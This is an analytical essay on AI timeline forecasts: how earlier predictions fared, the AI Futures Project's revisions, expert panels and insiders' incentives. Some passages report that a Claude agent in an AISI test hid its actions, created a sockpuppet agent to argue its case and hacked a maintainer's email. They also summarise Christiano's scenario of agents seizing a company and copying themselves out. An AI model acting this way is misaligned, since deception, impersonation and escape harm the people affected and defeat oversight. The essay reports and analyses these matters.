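| Research engineering | Fully or almost fully automated in December 2026 | Far from automated | No public sign of full automation |

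On the length of tasks, AI has done somewhat better than Redwood Research expected and far worse than the forecast seems to require.

The speed-up is harder to interpret. METR's figures imply that AI alone made Anthropic's overall progress about 70% faster. Redwood Research had written that engineers working ten times faster might raise the overall pace by only about that much. If both are right, Anthropic's engineers would be working at ten times their old speed, well ahead of the timeline. Redwood's conversion seems more likely to be wrong, perhaps because AI also helps with research outside engineering. But with seven months left before the deadline, the result is a reason not to conclude yet that the forecast has failed.

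### How AI 2027 did in its first year

*AI 2027* is easier to grade than most forecasts because it makes many numerical predictions. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that the quantities they had forecast were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. A preliminary update in July raised this to about 75%. At 65%, a year of progress in the scenario takes about 18 months in reality, and at 75% it takes about 16.

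Accuracy varied widely between individual predictions. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI fixes problems in real software, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. But OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, above the forecast of $18 billion. The company's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than the scenario predicted for leading companies.

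Some of the grades depend on choices Lifland and Kokotajlo had to make afterwards. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the two forecasters' model from April 2025, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error. AI's contribution to research was behind schedule mainly because they had lowered their estimate of where it stood in early 2025. Counting every prediction equally raises the average pace from about 65% to 75%, but they considered that a worse measure and led with the lower figure.

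They judged most of their descriptive predictions to be on pace. For example, they had correctly predicted that personal assistants able to order a meal would appear in mid-2025 but struggle to find many users, and that coding agents would begin to transform programming.

The authors graded their own forecasts, though they published the spreadsheet behind the numbers. More importantly, 2025 was the easy year to forecast. *AI 2027* became famous for predicting that in 2027 AI would take over AI research and soon become superintelligent. Good forecasts of revenue and early agents are only weak evidence for that prediction, because someone who expected progress to level off in 2026 could have made them too.

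### The cautious side

Many forecasts of slow progress have also failed. In 2021 the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt paid professional forecasters to predict AI models' test scores a year ahead. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, they expected a best score of 12.7%, and the actual figure was 50.3%. On MMLU, which covers exam questions in 57 subjects, they expected 57.1%, and the actual figure was 67.5%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that forecasters' predictions were too low again in a follow-up contest for 2023, and that AI experts' predictions were even further off.

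The largest test was a 2022 tournament in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity and the technologies behind them. Some were specialists, and others were "superforecasters", generalists with an excellent record of predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to AI developments that later happened.

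| What happened | Specialists' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

According to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, specialists expected AI to win Olympiad gold in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2035. It happened in 2025, three years after the forecasts, so the specialists were off by five years and the superforecasters by ten.

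All four forecasts missed, but the misses were not independent, because language models improved faster than people expected and this affected every outcome. The superforecasters' 10% is therefore closer to one wrong forecast than to four. The same people overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not always too pessimistic about technology.

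These results gave forecasters good reason to expect more from AI, but a newer panel was also surprised. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems each with a million-dollar prize. In August and September 2025, the median expert gave 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, was proved 14 months later.

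That low figure is partly due to the prize rules, which require at least two years between publication and award. Some respondents thought this made the early dates almost impossible. Others doubted AI itself, as did the president of the institute that awards the prizes, who said in June 2025 that "we're very far away" from AI contributing anything serious. Optimists often relied on a January 2025 statement by Demis Hassabis that Google DeepMind, working with a team of mathematicians, was close to solving one of the problems. He had a different problem in mind, but he was much closer than the institute's president to being right about whether AI could make a serious contribution.

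In the spring of 2026, AI also nearly reached one of the panel's year-end forecasts within weeks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey that opened on 20 April, when the longest task AI could complete with 80% success took a person about 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

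It is too early to check survey forecasts of AGI, but they have changed a lot. Sarma and colleagues note that between two surveys of AI researchers a year apart, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, and the date for the full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. If one year of news can move a forecast by decades, the earlier forecast was probably based on little evidence.

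Outsiders have sometimes overestimated AI progress. In a survey of forecasts for 2025 that Lifland and Kokotajlo cite, respondents predicted that the best model would score 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but it reached 81%. The same respondents underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two.

### Which kinds of claim come true

Forecasts of benchmark results have been the most accurate, provided that the forecaster follows the trend. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did no better across all subjects than a simple rule that continued the current trend. In late 2025, Redwood Research used METR's trend to predict a 16-hour horizon for the end of 2026. The actual figure is up to 27 hours, measured on newer and harder tasks. If the two figures are comparable, the forecast was too low by only three-quarters of a doubling,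 or less than three months at the current rate.

Trends can also change suddenly. Language models' scores on a puzzle test called ARC-AGI rose slowly from 0% in 2020 to 5% in 2024, and many people expected meaningful progress to take years. That December, OpenAI's o3 scored about 76%.

Companies have predicted their own next products well. They know what is in training, and they can often make a forecast come true by releasing something. Amodei's remark about the third safety level is one example, and Altman's remark about agents may be another.

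Forecasts of AI adoption have had mixed accuracy. AI companies' revenue beat most expectations, and programmers adopted AI very quickly, though later than Amodei predicted. Consumer agents were slow to catch on in 2025, and the effect on other companies' profits is still hard to detect. People inside AI companies may be especially bad at forecasting adoption because their colleagues start using the tools months or years before everyone else.

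No sweeping milestone, such as AI smarter than any human, has clearly arrived by the date an insider gave for it. But only forecasts with very early dates can have failed by now, and those came mostly from the boldest speakers, above all Musk, so the failures are weak evidence against insiders as a whole. It is too early to judge Shane Legg's forecast of a 50% chance of AGI by 2028 or the researchers' median of 2047. Milestones that AI has already reached, on the other hand, can prove wrong only the people who expected them later, so a list of AI's achievements will always make cautious forecasters look bad.

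### Why the record is thin

Sarma and colleagues consider the lack of resolved forecasts one of the field's main weaknesses, because there are too few to tell whether the things a forecaster calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Redwood Research's grading of Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code shows how little a single case proves. It interpreted Amodei as giving a 65% chance that this would happen within six months. The grader had expected otherwise, and reckoned that being right was worth a little over one bit of evidence. One bit doubles the odds, so a reader who had trusted the two men equally should then have favoured the sceptic by about two to one. Much of that advantage would have seemed less important a few months later, when AI's share of code did pass 90%.

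Vague wording leaves even fewer forecasts that can be checked, and a proof that settles one question may not settle a very similar one. Metaculus (2024), a forecasting site, asks when AI will solve a Millennium problem "operating independently" and have the result published in a peer-reviewed journal. Its 17 forecasters gave a median of December 2035. The Riemann proof doesn't count because Alpöge guided the work and released code instead of a paper, so the forecasters have not been proved wrong.

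Critics and insiders both remember past forecasts selectively. Critics remember the dates Musk missed but forget that superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning an Olympiad gold medal, which it then won. Insiders remember the predictions they got right, such as one Amodei recalled in his March 2025 talk. He said that he and others had predicted in 2019 that models would earn billions of dollars and help people write code within five years. His recollection may well be accurate, but he pointed to no dated text that anyone could check, and people rarely bring up old predictions that failed.

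In early 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the technology had advanced about as he expected in the three years since their previous interview, "plus or minus a year or two here and there", although he had not foreseen how much of the progress would be in code. An error of two years is large over a three-year period, and it could move a forecast of powerful AI from early 2027 to 2029.

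Even a much longer record might be little help in judging the risk of catastrophe. In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of the chance of human extinction were all close to zero.

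## What do forecasters outside the companies expect?

Forecasters outside the companies disagree even more than insiders do. Their forecasts for when AI will outperform skilled professionals range from 2027 to the 2050s, and several of the people with the earliest dates used to work at OpenAI.

### The AI Futures Project moves back to 2027

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, revised its dates three times in 2026. Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers, moved from late 2029 at the start of the year to mid-2028 in April and November 2027 in August.

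One reason for the April revision was that Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of how capable such an AI has to be. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that he had expected it to need a time horizon of three years at 80% success, but cut this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. At his estimated doubling time of four months, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

By August the group wanted a method that depended less on such guesses. Lifland and colleagues preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes programmers at the leading companies. They assumed that the gain, meaning uplift minus one, grows exponentially. If U₀ is today's uplift, U₁ is the uplift that would let a company do without its programmers, and d is the doubling time of the gain, then

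time to wait = d × log₂((U₁ − 1) / (U₀ − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling time of five months. These imply a wait of 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, until May 2028. His overall forecast was half a year earlier because he also used time horizons, company revenue and a fuller model.

The formula's inputs are hard to measure. Anthropic's staff surveys showed uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the gain above 1 doubled about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this doubling time to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview had been ahead of the long-term trend. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly out of respect for researchers who thought growth was slower. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, the date would be November 2027. If today's uplift were only 1.2, the top of the range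 in METR's experiment, a five-month doubling time would give May 2029.

In their August forecasts, the three authors disagreed most about how late an automated coder might arrive. Kokotajlo was 90% confident that it would arrive by April 2030, Brendan Halstead by January 2050 and Lifland by October 2070. Their median dates were only about two years apart.

On 5 November, METR published its assessment of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues took it to mean that AI was already making the company's progress 1.7 times as fast, which would put real progress five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August they had thought real progress was 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. On 10 November, all of them forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development much. In August even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given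 only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. In November the group also put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

The group used several methods to date the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
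| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing amount of uplift that comes with each point on Epoch AI's capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Use a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, which assumes that software progress feeds on itself | Some time in 2027 |
| Filter the group's full model to match METR's result | February 2027 |

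The straight-line method gives a date in 2027 even though it assumes that progress doesn't accelerate any further. Someone who doubts that an intelligence explosion is coming can therefore still accept the group's date for the researcher, as long as they accept its estimates of how good AI's research taste is now and how fast it is improving.

The AI Futures Model simulates progress many times under different assumptions. The filtered version keeps only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. In half of those, a superhuman AI researcher existed by February 2027. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026 moved the forecast later, because the speed-up grew more gradually in most of the remaining simulations.

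The methods give similar dates, but they share much of their evidence. METR's estimate and the automation levels both describe Anthropic, and staff have usually overestimated uplift. If Anthropic had an unusually good year, several of the methods would be wrong in the same direction.

Lifland and colleagues admit that METR's result was unlikely under their model. Even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up this large by November. Either the model was wrong or METR's estimate could be too high. Someone who had fully trusted the August model, and who thought a report like METR's was ten times as likely if the speed-up was real as if it was not, should now think there is about a 30% chance that it is real. Lifland and colleagues went much further because they decided that their model was at fault, but their analysis of what had gone wrong was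 preliminary and reached no strong conclusion.

Mowshowitz thinks the new forecast goes a little too far, but he would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher existed by the end of 2028. He also argues that people should have revised their forecasts months sooner, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already said publicly how fast their work was going.

### Christiano and Irving

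Paul Christiano gave the most alarming near-term forecast by a prominent researcher. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he told an audience in Toronto in November there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" and "meaningful risks even in the next six to 12 months". In an interview published on 16 November (*Paul Christiano*, Patel, 2026), he said the risk of a takeover over the next year looked more like 10% than 1%, and significantly more than 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. He also put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slowed down.

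Those figures imply a very pessimistic view of superintelligence. If a takeover within the year requires superintelligence, a risk above 10% means that AI would take over in more than 30% of the cases in which superintelligence arrives.

Christiano's main reason is that AI is automating its own development, which could rapidly increase the amount and quality of research. He thinks people would quite likely lose control at some point during a rapid intelligence explosion. In his view, no current approach to alignment is more likely than not to let people control superintelligence, and the hope is that AI systems will find a better one along the way.

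He also expects slowing down at that stage to be very difficult. He thinks the companies' security is too weak to stop someone from stealing a dangerous model that one of them held back, or the methods for building it. He therefore wants companies to pause improvements to their algorithms now, until they can protect them.

*Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises how Christiano thinks an AI takeover might happen. In this scenario, a swarm of agents inside an AI company gains effective control of it and copies itself to outside computers. Billions of copies then take over the internet's infrastructure and overthrow the US government. Häggström notes that Christiano stresses how uncertain the timing is.

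In Toronto, Christiano supported his fears by citing an incident that AISI reported in August. A Claude agent had posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, and a human maintainer was blocking it. According to Field, the agent tried to hide its actions, created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and argued for the change, and hacked the maintainer's email. This is closer to the behaviour people fear than the four incidents Anthropic described, in which the company found no attempt at concealment. But the agent was trying to complete the task AISI had given it, and people stopped it.

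Geoffrey Irving is even more pessimistic about the outcome but less specific about the date. He believes there is "about a 50% chance we all die" because of AI that is smarter than humans. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he writes that what people do over the next two to ten years will decide the outcome. This is his estimate of how long people may have to influence events. Superintelligence, and any deaths it causes, could come later.

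Irving puts the risk of catastrophe at about 50% because researchers still disagree about several fundamental questions, and he doesn't expect them to settle these before it is too late to change course. He says the figure isn't meant to be precise. But unresolved disagreement doesn't by itself make both outcomes equally likely. Someone just as unsure about the details could put the risk at 5% if they thought a catastrophe required many separate things to go wrong.

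Christiano, Irving and Kokotajlo all worked at OpenAI, so none of them is a complete outsider. Christiano led alignment work there and helped invent the company's method of training models on human ratings. He recently joined OpenAI's board, which may give him information that other forecasters lack, though he gave the interview as a private citizen. Irving also worked at DeepMind before he became chief scientist of AISI, a post he has since left. The three men's agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between people with unrelated backgrounds would be, because they come from a small community that has discussed these risks for years.

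### Panels, prediction platforms and surveys

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys superforecasters and a large panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in industry. It last asked about AGI in April and May 2026, about half a year before METR's report on Anthropic.

The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. It can cost at most five times as much to run as the human labour. The institute asked how likely it was that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and in what year they would agree if they did.

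The median expert gave an 80% probability that AGI will arrive this century. Assuming it does, the experts' median arrival year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. The Forecasting Research Institute puts 2050 in its headline, but that year assumes AGI arrives this century. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the experts' overall median is in the late 2050s.

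The panel's near-term forecasts already look slow. The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2028. Mythos Preview was at 3.1 hours in May. Reaching eight hours from there would take 1.4 doublings, or about five months at the current rate measured by METR. Even at half that rate, AI would reach eight hours by about March 2027.

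In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that superforecasters had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress the most, and experts somewhat less. Many people who underestimated progress on software tasks probably assumed slower progress in general, though they might still be right about AGI, since the institute's definition covers every white-collar occupation.

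Members of the panel expect AI to matter a great deal. The experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will have changed society about as much as electricity did, and a 35% chance that it will have changed society more, on the level of agriculture or the rise of humans. Over nine months, the superforecasters raised their average rating of AI's impact about twice as much as the experts did.

The institute has also asked about faster scenarios. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel's first report, gave a figure of 23% for "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days or weeks. The figure is a forecast of the percentage of the panel that would choose that description at the end of 2030, not a direct estimate of its probability. Someone who was sure that progress would be moderate, but expected a fifth of the panel to call it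 rapid, would have answered 20%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts of a catastrophe, defined as AI killing more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. If AI progress is slow, the median expert gives this a 0.08% chance by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2100. If AI at least matches the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030, those chances rise to 1% and 10%.

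The disagreement is about more than dates, because even when the institute told the experts to assume AI at least as good as the best humans by 2030, they gave a much lower risk than Irving or Christiano. Christiano's figure isn't directly comparable, since a takeover might kill fewer than 10% of people, but Irving's 50% chance of everyone dying is far higher than the experts' 10% chance of a much smaller disaster. In their written answers, some experts said they expected smaller disasters to lead to protective laws first. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage.

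Forecasters on prediction platforms expect AGI earlier than the panel does. *AGI Timelines* (2026), a newsletter, reports that in February 2026 the median forecast on Metaculus was 2031, with a 25% chance by 2027. In 2020 the median had been 2060. The site's main AGI question requires an AI to pass several tests, including convincing judges in a long conversation that it is a person and assembling a model car with a robot. An AI could pass all of these and still be worse than most accountants at accounting, so the Metaculus date should be earlier than the panel's. But the easier tests probably explain only part of the gap of about 20 years.

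The surveys of AI researchers are older. Their median forecast was 2061 in a paper published in 2018 and 2047 in 2023. Sarma and colleagues raise the possibility that these forecasts reflect a long-standing habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years ahead, whatever the evidence. The 2061 date was too distant to fit that habit, but the later dates fit it well, since the researchers' 2047 was 24 years away in 2023 and the panel's 2050 was 24 years away in 2026.

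### The case for "normal technology"

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known sceptical position in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They expect people and institutions to take decades to adapt to AI, as happened with earlier technologies. Its effects could still be enormous, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species that acts for itself and may become superintelligent.

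After some readers changed their minds because of GPT-5, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) explained that a disappointing model is not evidence for this view. By the same reasoning, an impressive model isn't evidence against it, which makes the view hard to test with benchmarks. Narayanan (2026) said in a July talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, that the view holds unless there is a break with the past, for example through recursive self-improvement. He took that possibility seriously but thought that no achievement in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work.

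In September, Narayanan addressed recursive self-improvement more directly, in response to Anthropic's chart of how much of its research AI was doing. He argued that people were jumping from one claim to another. Handing tasks to AI is not the same as automating a whole process, automating a process may not speed up progress, and faster progress need not lead to an intelligence explosion.

Narayanan's main evidence came from software. AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, and he says they release software only moderately faster, still need programmers and have not clearly made better products, although many people had expected a year earlier that output would surge and programmers would become obsolete at that point. He expects AI research to follow the same pattern.

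The best reply to this is METR's assessment, published two months later. If Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, the company has already crossed one of the gaps Narayanan described, between automation and faster progress. But the measurement relied heavily on benchmark scores, and he had warned that people can recognise real scientific progress only in retrospect. He also worried that researchers who all use similar models would have similar ideas, which would do little harm at first but more later.

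Narayanan expects people to remain a bottleneck. He argues that AI can take over anything someone understands well enough to describe as a task, but that people will still do the essential, hard-to-specify work between tasks. He does not base this argument on his own team's finding that AI agents lacked creativity and judgment in open-ended research projects, since developers might soon fix those weaknesses.

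The bottleneck may be partly a choice, though. OpenAI's planned automated researcher would set its own questions, which is work Narayanan expects people to keep. A company afraid of falling behind has a strong reason to let AI do more of that work, even if the results are somewhat worse. Narayanan wants people to keep enough of a role to stay in control, and he considers a fully closed loop of self-improvement a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a company uses. Amodei's proposed "speed limits" have the same aim.

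Some sceptics say the AI they use does not match the forecasters' descriptions. One reader who uses AI all day at work made this objection to Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030. Patel largely accepts the observation in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). He has argued for a year and a half that models are less productive because they lack basic abilities to learn, and he thinks it is wrong to expect a system like GPT-6 to automate all white-collar work. His forecast depends on AI research producing much better systems, so the reader's experience with current ones is only indirect evidence against it.

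LeCun doubts the technology itself because he thinks language models lack an understanding of the physical world and the ability to plan. His critics reply that he and others made similar claims about common sense and reasoning in 2019, and that models overcame many of those limits within a few years. LeCun has suggested that AGI could be several years away with a different approach. If AI systems become good enough at research to find that approach, human-level AI could arrive soon even if he is right about language models.

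In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) is more suspicious of the evidence because METR has close ties to the industry and because Anthropic made its redactions shortly before a share sale at a target valuation of $1.4 trillion. Neither fact shows which conclusion the missing evidence would support.

### What the disagreement turns on

The forecasts use different milestones and conditions, which makes some of the gaps look larger than they are.

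| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work, with no deliberate slowdown | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence, with no slowdown | About one in three within a year |
| Metaculus | February 2026 | AGI, by a set of tests | Median 2031 |
| Superforecasters on the panel | April–May 2026 | AGI in every non-physical occupation, on sale at a limited cost | Median 2047, if before 2100 |
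| Experts on the panel | April–May 2026 | The same | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Machines that outperform humans at every task | Median 2047 |

Different definitions explain little of the gap between the AI Futures Project's forecast and the panel's. The panel's AGI has to be on sale, and a company might keep its best system to itself for months. But the panel's AGI only has to beat a professional at the 90th percentile, while the AI Futures Project's system must beat the top experts. The AI Futures Project still gives its more skilled system about an even chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and the panel gives its AGI about a 20% chance by 2039.

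Distrust of METR's unpublished evidence also explains only part of the gap between the forecasts. In the AI Futures Project's August forecasts, which predate METR's report, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, already decades earlier than the panel's date for AGI. Accepting or rejecting the unpublished evidence changes his forecast by about a year.

Much more depends on whether automated AI research speeds up further AI research. In a recent debate with Kokotajlo, the AI researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50% (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel, 2026). Both consider this a fairly small difference. But Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. Once the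 chance of an early explosion falls below half, the median depends on how fast AI advances without one, and it can shift by a decade.

Physical constraints and slow adoption matter more for some forecasts than for others. Full automation requires robots, factories and millions of employers to change how they work, so it could easily take until 2040 even if AI surpassed every scientist in 2028. Erdil expects that by 2027 AI will control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed, which is useful but far from running a factory. Narayanan is probably right that no single laboratory result will put everyone out of work within months.

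Christiano's scenario could happen while hospitals and law firms are still deciding whether to buy AI, because it begins with agents inside one company and spreads through computers that already exist. It does require AI that has trained mostly in data centres to cope with people and institutions that fight back. He expects superintelligence to learn quickly from real-world experience, but nobody has tested that. People who think real-world skill comes only from long practice have a good reason to expect a later and less sudden danger, even if they accept every measurement of how fast AI is improving at software and mathematics.

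## How much weight should insiders' forecasts get?

Many forecasters outside the companies rely on what insiders tell them. The AI Futures Project changed its forecast dates after METR reported on Anthropic, and METR relied on Anthropic's data and staff. A bias inside the companies can therefore spread to forecasts that look independent.

An insider's forecast is good evidence if the insider would probably have said something different had it been false. If a chief executive would predict powerful AI within three years whatever the company's data showed, the prediction gives listeners no information. Financial interests and a company's choice of whom to hire can both weaken testimony in this way.

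### Reasons to predict early dates

Predicting that powerful AI will arrive soon helps an AI company raise money. On 19 November 2026 Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the largest public share offering in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The valuation in AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) is about 22 times Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate. Investors who pay that much expect AI to become far more valuable, and an executive has little reason to correct them. Many employees have the same interest, because share sales by Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX could make a lot of their staff very wealthy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*.

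Someone who counts an AI company's forecast and its spending on data centres as two pieces of evidence may be counting one belief twice. Sarma and colleagues count investment among the more robust signs of where AI is heading, because the companies are risking their own money. But they also point out that the biggest investors often make the boldest forecasts, and may be spending partly from fear that a rival will get there first. Barfield (2025), in *Startups and academics clash*, adds that the forecasts help justify the spending.

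Early dates probably also help with hiring, since ambitious engineers want to work where they expect the breakthrough. An AI forecast that began as wishful thinking could then come true partly because investors and engineers believed it. Sarma and colleagues compare AI forecasts to Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a steady rate. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because chipmakers believed they would fall behind if they did not keep up.

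Companies may also want to influence regulation. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told Barfield that companies present AI as so dangerous that only they can operate it, which leaves everyone else dependent on them. A company that wants no new rules can also benefit from forecasting that superintelligence is close, because it can then argue that rules would let China build it first.

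Even honest staff would give early dates on average because of who joins. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on the future of AI at Cambridge, told Barfield that people who are very optimistic about current methods are more likely to work at the companies betting on them. Suppose 20% of AI researchers expect superintelligence soon and are eight times as likely as the others to join a leading company. Two-thirds of the company's researchers would then expect superintelligence soon, even though nobody had lied or seen secret data.

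Universities may have the opposite bias, because doubters are more likely to stay there. In an early 2025 survey that Barfield cites, more than three-quarters of respondents thought "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce AGI. That result is now old, and companies have changed their methods as well as making models bigger, but it shows how different the two groups' starting points were.

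Selection has a less predictable effect on beliefs about danger. Someone who thinks superintelligence is near and will probably kill everyone has a strong reason not to help build it, and Coxon and Benton both left. Others join because they want to make it safer. The people who remain could be either more worried or less worried than the average researcher.

### Reasons to sound calm

Companies also have reasons to play down danger, since public alarm can lead to strict rules and drive customers away. After Coxon resigned, Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares, pointed to its tests for dangerous abilities and its policy on when to slow development, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The reply may have been accurate, but Anthropic would probably have said something similar even if its safeguards were weaker.

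Legal liability can push a company to understate or overstate risks. If a company says publicly that its product could cause a catastrophe, anyone who later sues it can quote the statement. But a company that sells shares must tell investors about serious risks, and its lawyers would rather list too many than too few.

Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, notes that the company acknowledged this concern within its own organisation. Anthropic also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from an AI catastrophe. The prospectus's section on risks has nearly 70,000 words, more than four times as many as Meta's, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*.

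Such a long list includes remote dangers as well as likely ones, so the warning about humanity doesn't show how probable Anthropic's executives consider a catastrophe. Some narrower admissions in the prospectus are more informative, because they describe something the company has already seen and could discourage people from buying shares. Anthropic told investors that its models had become better at circumventing some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result".

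A company probably benefits most from saying that AI will soon be very powerful and that the company has it under control. Statements that make both claims deserve the most skepticism. Self-interest is a less convincing explanation when an employee makes the first claim but publicly denies the second.

### Are the warnings marketing?

Some critics think frightening messages sell AI too. Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that a warning of extinction also advertises how powerful the technology is. Richard Seymour goes further in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He thinks insiders who warn of extinction really mean that their own work is supremely important and demands unprecedented investment. He also points out that the warnings have not hurt business. Anthropic's record share sale two months later fits this, since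 investors bought the shares after the company had warned them about the end of humanity.

But a warning can be good for business and still be true and sincere. Companies that sell smoke alarms profit from the fear of fire, and fire is still a real danger. We can test the charge that insiders' warnings are marketing by looking at what insiders do when a warning goes against their own interests.

Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, giving up promised shares, the first of which would have become his two months later. Coxon said he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". But he still owned a stake in OpenAI, so he could profit if his warning made investors more excited about AI. That seems an unlikely motive, because he also said the world might need a temporary ban on improving models, which would probably make the stake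 less valuable. Mills notes that earlier researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years and had presumably received their shares before leaving.

Daniel Kokotajlo also took a financial risk when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, he conceded that company leaders' predictions might contain "a lot of marketing hype", but said that many researchers at those companies believed the predictions.

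These sacrifices are good evidence that the insiders believe their forecasts, since people rarely make sacrifices to promote a former employer's product. They are not much evidence that the forecasts are accurate, because many people have given up careers and savings over predictions that turned out to be wrong.

Drake Thomas's offer to give up his equity for a 1% better chance of survival is weaker evidence, because nobody can accept it. Thomas insisted that he and his colleagues were scared, not doing clever marketing, but Zeteo asked whether they would give up their shares once the sale brought in billions. Even if Thomas is sincere, we can infer little from the offer about how large he thinks the risk is. A 1% improvement is possible only if the risk is at least 1%, but someone who put it at 2% could make the same offer as someone who put it at 50%.

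Amodei's call for a slowdown is harder to interpret. A real slowdown could be very expensive for Anthropic, which has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing. Mills notes that some contracts require minimum payments regardless of customer demand. But a joint slowdown could also protect leading companies from competition, and until one happens, Anthropic loses little by calling for it. Anthropic sold its shares less than ten weeks after Amodei's essay. In its prospectus, it said that its success depended largely on having the best frontier models, and that these models' abilities could advance faster than its safety measures.

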